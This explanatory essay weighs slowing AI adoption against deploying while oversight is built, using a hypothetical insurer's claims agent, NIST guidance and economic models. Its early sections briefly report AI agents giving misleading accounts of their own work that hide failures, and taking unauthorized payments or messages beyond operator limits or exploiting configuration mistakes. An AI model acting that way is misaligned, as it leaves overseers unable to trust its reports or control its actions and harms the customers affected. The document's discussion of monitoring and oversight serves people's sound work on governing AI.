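# Should Organizations Slow AI Adoption Until They Can Oversee It?

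## What organizations are deciding when they deploy AI

An organization adopts artificial intelligence (AI) when it starts using AI in its work, whether in a first trial or in daily operations. It deploys a particular AI system when it puts that system into live use, where the output has real effects, such as a letter sent to a customer, a payment made or a record changed. Adoption is already common. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from Census Bureau data that about 41% of US firms with 250 or more employees were using AI by October 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and put the share of firms using AI at 69%.

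Oversight capacity is having enough people, tools and authority to know what an AI system is doing, check it, stop it and repair the damage if something goes wrong. Building this capacity usually takes longer than installing the software, which can take an afternoon, so managers have to decide what to do in the meantime.

### From assistants to agents

The most familiar workplace AI is the assistant, a chatbot or writing aid that drafts an email or summarizes a contract for an employee, who then decides what to do with the text. Some employees use these tools without their employer's approval or knowledge, which security teams call shadow AI.

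Organizations also acquire AI inside software they buy for other reasons. A recruitment package might rank applicants, or an accounting program might flag unusual invoices, and the buyer may not think of either as an AI deployment. Oversight is difficult because the vendor holds much of the relevant knowledge. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned in 2023 that a system's developer may not be open about how it measured the risks, and that its measures may not match those of the organization using the system.

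An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, with limited human involvement. For example, it might look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer. Under the US government's current definition, agents can take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write that instead of "AI", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

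Most of the agents that companies ran in 2025 had little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 deployments closely. It found that 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than 10 steps before a person had to step in, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, staff had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tested leading models on realistic tasks, considered the short runs sensible because those models were not yet reliable enough for long unsupervised work.

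Those step counts probably understate what organizations allow now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that both the number of agents and their autonomy rose sharply during 2025 and into 2026.

### Why an agent needs more oversight than a tool that suggests

When an AI assistant suggests a refund of the wrong amount, a member of staff has a chance to notice before any money moves, but an agent that issues refunds itself will already have sent the money. The harder question is how anyone would catch the error.

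Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the two usual safeguards, reviewing finished output and testing before release, both weaken once a system acts over many steps. An agent can produce a good report but delete a file along the way, and nobody will learn about the deletion from the report. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, including reports that hide failures. Testing is limited because an agent is useful for finding its own route through a task, so testers cannot list every route in advance, and tests of long action sequences cost more than most organizations can afford. The paper concludes that people have to supervise agents as they run, but that this is also difficult because an agent generates plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them.

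The strength of this position paper's argument depends on how much autonomy an agent has. An agent that takes four steps in a fixed order is not much harder to test than ordinary software, but one with a goal, a login and hours to act on its own is much harder.

The three US agencies use the term "control incident" for the failure that worries them most, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. Their examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized messages to outsiders. The term excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. The agencies also advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, so a forgotten permission that was harmless for years can become harmful.

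### Seven parts of oversight capacity

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations of any size or sector. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting rules and assigning responsibilities, "map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking it, and "manage" means acting on the results.

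As of December 2026, version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current, although NIST says on the framework's web page that a revision is under way. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, topics that don't affect how an organization tracks or shuts down a system. NIST has added a supplement on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note on critical infrastructure (April 2026).

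NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central list, contains 72 outcomes, which NIST does not intend as a checklist. Seven parts cover most of what organizations need to oversee systems in use. The October 2026 guidance adds details for agents. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them.

1. A register of systems lists every AI system in use, including features inside purchased software. Without one, nobody can check or stop a system that nobody knows about.
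2. A named owner has the authority to change a system or switch it off, and NIST expects executives to take responsibility for the risks of deployment. Where no owner exists, each team assumes that another team is dealing with the problem.
3. Limits on access restrict an agent to the data, tools and network connections its task requires. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, has noticed engineers handing agents their own login credentials; after that, one mistake can reach everything the engineer can reach, and the logs may not distinguish the two.
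4. Monitoring means recording what a system does in live use and raising an alert when something looks wrong. An organization that skips it hears about errors from the people they harmed.
5. Human review is a person checking an output or action before or after it takes effect. Without it, mistakes that look plausible go through, because monitoring mostly catches what somebody thought to measure.
6. A way to stop and roll back lets staff halt a system quickly and return it to its earlier state after a faulty change. If they lack one, the damage continues while they work out who can switch the thing off.
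7. Incident response is a prepared routine for detecting, containing and recovering from a failure, which the three agencies want organizations to practise in drills. Staff who have to improvise tend to lose the evidence and restart the system with the fault still in it.

These parts can only partly substitute for one another. Staff can't recall an email or reliably recover a payment, so an agent that sends either needs tighter access limits and more review than an agent whose changes staff can always reverse. Responsibility also extends beyond the organization. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

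Governance, meaning the rules and assigned responsibilities for AI use, is different from the capacity to oversee AI. A policy may require a person to approve every refund even if nobody has the time and knowledge to do it. ISACA describes a wide gap between AI governance in theory and the way AI applications behave in practice. A fair test of each rule or responsibility is whether a particular person could carry it out today.

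Not every system needs all seven in full. A tool that summarizes meeting notes may need only an entry in the register and an owner. NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance and cautions that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because it spreads scarce resources over trivial dangers.

### An insurer with a fast claims agent

A hypothetical insurer has bought an AI agent to handle its home and motor claims. The agent reads each claim, compares it with the customer's policy, sets an amount, and then pays or refuses. At full speed it could settle 2,000 claims a day. The insurer has 20 staff who know claims well enough to check the agent's decisions, or one for every 100 of those claims.

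If the agent overpays a claim, the insurer loses money, though it may recover some of it. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss, and the insurer may never find out, because some customers will give up without complaining. A manager who looks only at complaints and payment totals would miss many wrong refusals.

### Four meanings of "slow"

Suppose the insurer's risk officer says that the company should slow down. She could mean at least four things.

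She might want to stop all use of AI, in claims and perhaps everywhere else. NIST reserves something like this for extreme cases. Where severe harm is happening or catastrophic risk is present, it wants development and deployment of the system to stop safely until the organization can manage the risk. A general ban goes much further, and it also keeps the organization from learning through use. ISACA warns that developers are likely to bypass governance that slows them too much, and a ban that staff think unreasonable could push them towards shadow AI.

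Or she might want to hold each system until it passes a check. The insurer would keep the claims agent away from live claims but go on using its other tools. NIST's framework includes a decision on whether deployment should proceed, and *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a detailed method for making it. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), begins with running the agent on representative cases. The evaluators then look for the cheapest oversight policy, a rule for when a person steps in, that still meets the organization's limits on errors and risk. They freeze that policy and try it on cases they had set aside, so the test covers the agent and its human checkers together. For the insurer, the result might be that the agent is good enough provided that staff approve every refusal. The weak point is that, as Mitchell and colleagues note, no set of test cases contains every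 way an agent can fail.

A third possibility is to cap the agent's volume or permissions. The agent goes live immediately, but it handles only 200 claims a day, or only claims below a certain sum, or it prepares payments that an employee must release. A volume cap limits how much damage can build up before someone notices, while a permission cap rules out some kinds of damage altogether. The short runs that Pan and colleagues found are permission caps, which the companies deliberately chose to keep their systems stable.

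Finally, she might mean release in stages. The agent starts with 50 claims a day, moves to 200 if the results are good, and then to 1,000 if they are still good. Unlike a plain cap, a staged rollout is built around a rule for raising the limit. The first stage can be a pilot, meaning a small step that the insurer can abandon with little loss. ISACA recommends much the same order of running pilots, measuring them, revising policies based on the results, and then scaling up.

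Managers who confuse these decisions can argue for months over a small disagreement. A risk officer may say "slow down" and mean a cap of 200 claims a day. The head of claims hears a ban and replies that customers already wait too long for their money. That objection is much weaker against a cap, and the two might agree on 200 claims a day for the first month if either mentioned a number. Arguments against testing can involve the same confusion. If tests cannot reveal every failure, that is a reason to release in stages rather than rely on a single check before full release.

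### Where the disagreement is real

Some disagreement remains even when everyone has defined their terms. One position is that the insurer should keep the agent off live claims until all seven parts of oversight capacity are in place. Another is that the insurer should go ahead, because it will find out what oversight it needs only by using the agent and fixing what breaks. A third is that the agent's workload and permissions should grow only as fast as the insurer's ability to check, stop and repair its work.

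People who hold these positions often want the same things but disagree about facts. One is how serious the agent's errors are and how many the insurer can undo. If nearly all of them are small and reversible, waiting looks overly cautious. Another is where knowledge about safe use comes from. Some of it arrives with time, as other firms publish their failures and vendors improve their tools. This learning by waiting gives a delay what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Other knowledge comes only from using the technology, or learning by doing, and an insurer can't get it by waiting. People also disagree about how much a delay would harm customers in the queue, and the firm if its competitors move first.

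The third position also depends on whether twenty people can review a fast agent's work well enough for their approval to be a meaningful check, and whether managers will keep to the limit they set, even after three months without incident and with a growing backlog of claims.

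## The case for waiting until oversight is in place

People who favor waiting think the insurer should hold back its claims agent until all seven parts of oversight capacity work, even if that takes a year.

Some of the bluntest advocates of waiting are addressing the companies that build AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and answered the suggestion of slowing to about 50 with "You need to stop the car!" In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He would prevent AI that threatens human existence "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". Dario Amodei, who runs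 the AI developer Anthropic, is milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable".

A claims agent is much less dangerous than the systems these three discuss. Their reasoning still applies if the agent can do irreversible harm, outsiders bear part of that harm, controls are harder to add after launch, and people learn more about the agent over time.

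### Why delay might pay

Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a claim for a flooded kitchen. If the insurer finds the error eight months later, it can still pay the claim, but by then the customer may have borrowed at a high rate or moved out. Advocates of waiting give the most weight to errors like this, because the company knows what a pause would cost but may not be able to put an upper limit on the harm.

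A wrongly refused claim appears as a saving in the insurer's accounts, so an agent that refuses too often can look successful even to managers who aren't callous.

Some controls are harder to add later, but others are not. A manager can set a daily cap at any time, and doing so takes only minutes. But if the agent ran for three months without keeping records, nobody can find out why it refused a particular claim. Skills are also hard to restore. Once the experienced claims handlers have left or moved to other work, the insurer has lost the people who could review the agent's decisions and take over if it had to be switched off.

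The claim that organizations can learn by waiting is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on others adopting AI first and being willing to discuss their experience.

### A formal version

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put most of this reasoning into a mathematical model of an economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the harm there continues.

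When should a planner who counts everyone's losses let a sector switch? In simplified notation, when

N − O > p × a × s × [O / (r − g) + (D − N) / (r − h)]

The left side is this year's gain, which is the new technology's output (N) minus the old one's (O). On the right, p is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, a is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and s is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck. Its first part is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up for good, and its second part is the yearly harm (D) minus the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate r minus a growth rate (g for the old technology, h for the new) converts a yearly amount into the value of the whole future stream.

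Each year without a disaster lowers p. In the paper's numerical example, p starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. Meanwhile, the new technology grows faster than the old one, so the left side increases. Sectors therefore switch gradually, starting with those where the possible harm is smallest. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would get stuck and that harm would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

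If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because its harms grow with its abilities, so being stuck with it does more damage. But adoption should start earlier. With these numbers, the first sector switches after about 9 years in the faster case, compared with about 18 in the slower one. Faster progress justifies a slower spread only when the potential harms are large. When the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

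Private firms apply the same rule but count only the part of D that falls on them. In the paper's illustration, a firm counts the square root of the full harm, so a harm of four times output counts as only twice output. Full adoption then comes about 13 years too early in the slower case and about 19 years too early in the faster one. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms.

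An insurer should not give the timescales much weight, because the 20% is double a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims agents. The most useful term for a manager is s. If it is zero, the right side disappears and the planner switches as soon as the new technology is better. The formal case for waiting therefore applies to systems that an organization could not back out of, and does not support delaying a tool that staff could drop tomorrow without harm.

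Their idea of a regulatory sandbox also works inside a company. It lets sectors with little potential for harm choose freely whether to adopt a technology and holds back the others until a set date. The insurer could release its meeting-notes tool today and keep the agent from handling refusals until the spring.

The model's most important assumption is that adoption doesn't speed up learning, so p falls at the same speed whether one sector has adopted or all of them have. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they concede that early adoption may teach society how to use it safely, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024) builds a model in which use can reveal the harms, and the argument for deploying now starts from that possibility.

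### When everyone draws on the same scarce capacity

Rapid adoption can do damage even when everyone knows exactly what a technology will do. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) fixes the share of labor tasks that AI eventually automates at 35% and varies only how quickly automation reaches that level. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its eventual level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

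Workers who lose their jobs have to retrain, and the retraining system can get only so many people back into work each year. When displacement is faster, each person waits longer. Those who finish retraining enter the same occupations at about the same time, which pushes wages down. More displaced workers also leave the labor force for good, 26% on the fast path compared with 8% on the slow path.

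The 8% comes from a US survey of displaced workers, to which Levy Yeyati fitted the model. The 26% is the fitted model's prediction, which depends on a retraining capacity that he assumed because nobody has measured it. With half that capacity, the figures rise to 24% and 45%. He does not conclude that the slow path is always better. At the reference capacity, the fast path's benefits outweigh its harms if AI's remaining gain in labor productivity exceeds 7.2%, and the OECD scenarios he uses for comparison range from about 4% to about 9%.

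He also calculates that, at the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker imposes a loss on the other people in the queue worth 1.29 years of average earnings. A firm that automates a job bears none of this loss, so it may automate too early, like the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

The insurer can have a similar problem if its claims and underwriting departments both launch agents that need the same 20 reviewers. Each launch slows the checks on the other agent, and neither manager's budget reflects the delay she causes the other department. A company can easily fix this by having one executive control both launches, but nobody has that control across an economy.

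Other parts of the model do not apply to the insurer. A displaced worker who waits too long may never return to work, whereas an unchecked claim stays in the queue, and the insurer can slow the agent the same afternoon. Levy Yeyati holds capacity fixed in his main results, and letting it grow by 5% a year lowers the break-even gain only from 7.2% to 6.5%. But a company can hire faster than that and might double a team of 20 in a few months.

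His results also suggest that companies may gain little from slowing down if they change nothing else. As retraining capacity shrinks, the benefit of a slower transition first rises, then falls once places are so scarce that many workers drop out even on the slow path. Similarly, if an insurer had almost no reviewers, the agent would overwhelm them even at half speed.

### Rules that make oversight a condition of use

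Some governments already apply a version of the waiting rule to particular uses of AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memo, a system is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

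Under the rule, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, and limited pilots that meet certain conditions can go ahead without the full set of practices. The pilot exemption is sensible, since an agency can hardly test human oversight without a system to oversee. The waiver provision is weaker, because the agency that wants the system also decides whether to grant the waiver.

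Under the European Union's AI Act, organizations that deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so an agent that settles home and motor claims would probably fall outside it, even though a wrongly refused claim could cost a family far more than a mispriced premium.

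The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards were late. Deployers need to check which date now applies to them. The proposal would delay the oversight rules while letting organizations keep using the systems, which is the opposite of what an advocate of waiting would want.

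### A company that slowed itself

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was voluntarily delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

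Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, who quotes the promise in full, wrote that its inadequacy left him nearly speechless.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of both measures. In its model, the six-week training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day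 wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

These figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much later a capability arrives. Anthropic said it delayed training to improve security and alignment first. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the next model, even if the delay makes that model arrive only three days later. Although the estimate is strong evidence that the delay hardly slows AI down, it only weakly indicates whether the time was useful.

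Outsiders can't easily tell whether an announced pause changes a developer's plans. Under the post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages it had already planned. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit, who have nearly the same access as employees, are better placed to tell.

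The insurer could copy the useful part of this. If it delays the agent's launch by six weeks while its engineers keep connecting systems and preparing test cases, the date for full use may hardly change, and the oversight team gets six extra weeks.

### Waiting helps only if someone is learning

The main objection to waiting is that delay alone does not improve oversight. An insurer can postpone deploying its AI agent for a year and still have the same 20 reviewers, no logs and no way to reverse a payment.

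Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a pause is worthwhile. He considers an AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Running the current model adds risk every month, and each step up to a stronger model adds further risk, however slowly the developer takes it. Safety knowledge reduces both risks.

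For a short pause after which the developer resumes the same path, the value of each month is

m × A − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. In Gan's example the whole danger ahead at the start is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month then adds protection of 0.086 and costs 0.002 in extra exposure, so waiting is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later the current model becomes more dangerous and less danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. By month 16 of an 18-month development path, a pause does more harm than good.

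If the safety research produces nothing, m is zero and only the harm from slowing down remains. One rule in Gan's example slows development by reserving fixed shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. When the safety research is useless, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer operates dangerous models for longer. All these numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan does not offer them as estimates, and the formula does not depend on them.

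Doing all the learning first is also not necessarily best. Gan compares a 12-month pause at the start with the same pause later. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, pausing immediately is best, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research instead triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what the developer learns early goes out of date, the best time to pause is about nine months in. The advantage over pausing immediately is only about three percentage points, and either change alone makes almost no difference.

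The case for waiting depends on what AI an organization already runs. An insurer that has not deployed its agent has a w close to zero, so almost any learning justifies the wait on safety grounds. The insurer then has only to weigh the benefits that it and its customers forgo. If an insurer's agent is already settling claims with poor supervision, postponing the next upgrade does not reduce the current danger, and the insurer would do better to restrict the agent it has. The same applies to a company that announces a pause while its staff keep using unapproved AI tools.

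Early lessons can go out of date in an office too. Reviewers may spend six months learning one agent's typical mistakes, only for the vendor to replace it with another that makes different ones. Logs, access limits and a practised shutdown routine should remain much more useful after the change, so the insurer has reason to build those first and leave the detailed review training until it knows which agent it will use.

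Gan's central result concerns two promises that are hard to keep together: a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. In his example, safety knowledge has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17 months even with every chip used for safety research, and the deadline is 30 months. If the research is only half as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises. A manager makes the same pair of promises when she tells her board that the claims agent will go live in June and that it will not go live before oversight is ready. Unless she knows how fast her staff can build the capacity for oversight, she should decide in advance which promise she will break if she can't keep both.

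## The case for deploying now and building oversight through use

Given that choice, many managers would keep the June date and finish building the oversight afterwards. Some are just impatient, but others reason that an organization learns to oversee AI mainly by using it, so waiting would also postpone the experience they need to oversee it well.

### Who argues for going ahead

Sam Altman, who runs the AI developer OpenAI, made this argument in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that the risks are real and said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". He was talking about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where learning from mistakes is much harder to justify than in home insurance.

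Consultancies make a commercial version of the argument. In *The Second Mover Advantage*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report, Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) argue that companies that invested before 2025 often overpaid for technology that wasn't ready. Those that invest in 2025 or 2026 get mature products cheaply while they can still pull ahead of competitors, and those that start in 2027 or later will pay about the same and only catch up. Companies that "continue to run pilots while waiting for perfect conditions" will miss their chance.

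BCG sells AI services and has published jointly with OpenAI, so it benefits when clients adopt quickly. It describes its curves as only illustrative. Its best evidence is that 65% of companies with AI built into their strategy report a significant effect on profit, against 10% of those at an early stage, but this may be because well-run companies adopt sooner. BCG also says that companies that held back did better until 2024, which supports waiting.

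Articles published by EY and the consultancy Bain, which both sell AI services, argue against delay but still call for oversight. The EY article, which gives its author's views and not the firm's, tells companies on the sidelines that "the time to watch is over". Its author also writes that "The real risk isn’t inaction – it’s ungoverned action", and recommends that boards set up a register of AI models, name an accountable leader and audit regularly. Bain's *What is AI governance* lists the new risks that agents bring, then adds "These aren’t reasons to wait" and recommends building strong controls early.

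### Four arguments for learning through use

**An organization can't design controls for failures it hasn't encountered.** Von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied new factory equipment in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* and noted that machines that had worked very well in the development laboratory often failed soon after they were put to real use. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found that different settings hold different clues to the same problem, so engineers can't work everything out at their desks. An insurer's test claims are probably complete and legible, but real customers send a photograph of the wrong room or claim twice because they heard nothing the first time.

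The argument is strong for controls that target a particular failure, such as a check for duplicate claims, but weak for general controls such as a log, a spending limit or an off switch. General controls work against failures that nobody has imagined, and the insurer can install them before it has seen any errors.

**Staff learn to check AI by working with it.** Some evidence comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. *The Human in the Loop Illusion* interprets this as a deliberate change from approving everything to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's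 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* questions this interpretation because the experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The figures count interruptions, not the mistakes that people caught or missed, so they can't show whether oversight improves with use. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more interruptions. A claims handler can't test a refusal the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works. PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies* reports that Singapore's government framework for agents warns of the opposite effect, in which people place too much trust in systems that have worked well so far.

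**Competitors and fraudsters can use AI while the insurer is still preparing.** A competitor that pays claims within the hour will win customers however carefully the insurer prepares, and fraudsters can fake photographs of water damage before the insurer has finished its AI policy. The threat from fraudsters is a reason to start using AI to detect forged photographs, but not to let an agent make payments with little supervision, because that would give fraudsters a new target.

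As for rivals, BCG itself expects latecomers to get the same capabilities at roughly the same cost, so what they lose is a lead. Fast progress can even be a reason to hold off. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, who works at a venture capital firm, models a company that can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait and decide later. He assumes that waiting adds nothing to the company's own skill at choosing tasks, checking output and handling exceptions, which is the advocates' main premise. Even so, faster progress makes deploying now less attractive compared with waiting when

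k × q > ρ × (k + d)

Here k is the company's present skill, d is the skill it would gain from full deployment, q is the chance that deploying later will be worthwhile, and ρ is the share of future improvement that a system installed today could absorb. If full deployment would raise the company's skill by half and q is 80%, faster progress favors waiting when today's system could absorb less than about 53% of the improvement. A company that has built its whole claims process around one vendor's model may well be below that threshold.

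Tewari's pilot is better than waiting if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. But that skill has to carry over to the full system, and a pilot on 50 easy claims with the vendor's engineers in the room might teach the insurer's staff almost nothing.

**Organizations can never meet a standard of readiness that keeps changing.** *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of leaders expected their companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared. Vendors replace their models and regulators rewrite their guidance; Singapore calls its framework a "living document". If being ready means having controls that suit the latest system, every update delays the launch. Staff may also work around the rules while they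 wait. According to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Akira Bell, chief information officer of the research company Mathematica, said the things people did to get around the rules "were the things that kept me up at night".

This is a good objection to a vague standard. A risk officer can answer it by writing a short list of controls, with a date, and agreeing not to add to the list unless something goes wrong.

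### Gans's model

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about AI's harms over time, no matter how much anyone uses it. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning." In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), he works out what happens if people learn about harms only through use.

As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, here in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. With probability µ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b, so the planner would not adopt AI known to be harmful. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share adopted, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

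If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 28% chance that AI is harmful, and she adopts it in half of the places she could. If nothing goes wrong, she should lower her estimate to about 16%.

Now suppose that she can withdraw AI in the second period if it proves harmful. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

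The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, which may be a loss. The last is the benefit in the second period if AI proves harmless, with δ as the discount on later gains. If it proves harmful, she withdraws it and the second period is worth zero. The whole expression is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof gives a plus.)

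With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25% when she cannot learn from using it. If she can learn, the limit rises to about 39%. Between those two figures, she should adopt AI everywhere even though she expects a loss in the first period, because she can keep it if it is safe and drop it if it isn't.

Under lab learning, the effect disappears because the planner learns as much about the harm over time whether or not she adopts AI. She should therefore adopt in the first period only if AI already looks worthwhile.

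### When nobody can undo the harm

Gans also considers permanent adoption, where the planner must keep in the second period whatever she adopts in the first. Each extra unit still raises the chance of discovering the harm, but it also adds to the harm she is then stuck with. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption, using the same benefit, damage and discount factor.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, permanent |
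|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere | 69% |
| 28% | Nowhere | Everywhere | 42% |
| 35% | Nowhere | Everywhere | Nowhere |

An optimist who would have adopted AI everywhere should now hold back part of it to see what happens, while a mild pessimist who would have adopted nothing should still try some. At 35%, the experiment isn't worth running for the knowledge it would provide. Learning through use can therefore still be justified despite irreversibility, but not at full scale.

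Gans is himself fairly cautious. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and for ways to make adoption more reversible. An insurer can make adoption somewhat more reversible on its own by keeping its experienced claims handlers, keeping the old system running for a few months, and recording every decision in enough detail for staff to reopen it.

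The all-or-nothing advice in the reversible case also comes from the assumption that knowledge grows in strict proportion to use. Guerreiro and colleagues relax this assumption so that a small trial can produce more information than its size would suggest. With one plausible setting of their formula (α = 0.25), testing on 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 32% chance of producing the information, compared with 1% under strict proportion. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues say people had often thought it implausible that a company would do this.

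Learning can also come from use and the passage of time at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this combination in *Technology Speed Limits*.

### When somebody else bears the harm

Gans's planner takes all the damage into account, and Gans makes clear that he is not modeling firms. The insurer's position is different because its customers bear the loss from wrong refusals.

Gans notes in his paper that if the benefit of AI is larger than the damage, the planner should carry on with it whether or not she learns that it is harmful. Wrongly refusing a claim may do society far more damage than the agent's speed is worth, but the benefit may be larger for the insurer, which counts only the complaints and the occasional lawsuit. The insurer would then have no selfish reason to find out how many refusals are wrong, since the answer wouldn't change what it does.

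Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at the developer's choices. In their model, a developer that bears none of the harm to outsiders skips testing and releases its product to everyone in the first period, as long as customers will pay for it. A developer that bears a little of the harm does test when the risk looks high, but on more people than society would want. If the harm then falls in a middle range, the developer keeps the product on the market when society would have withdrawn it.

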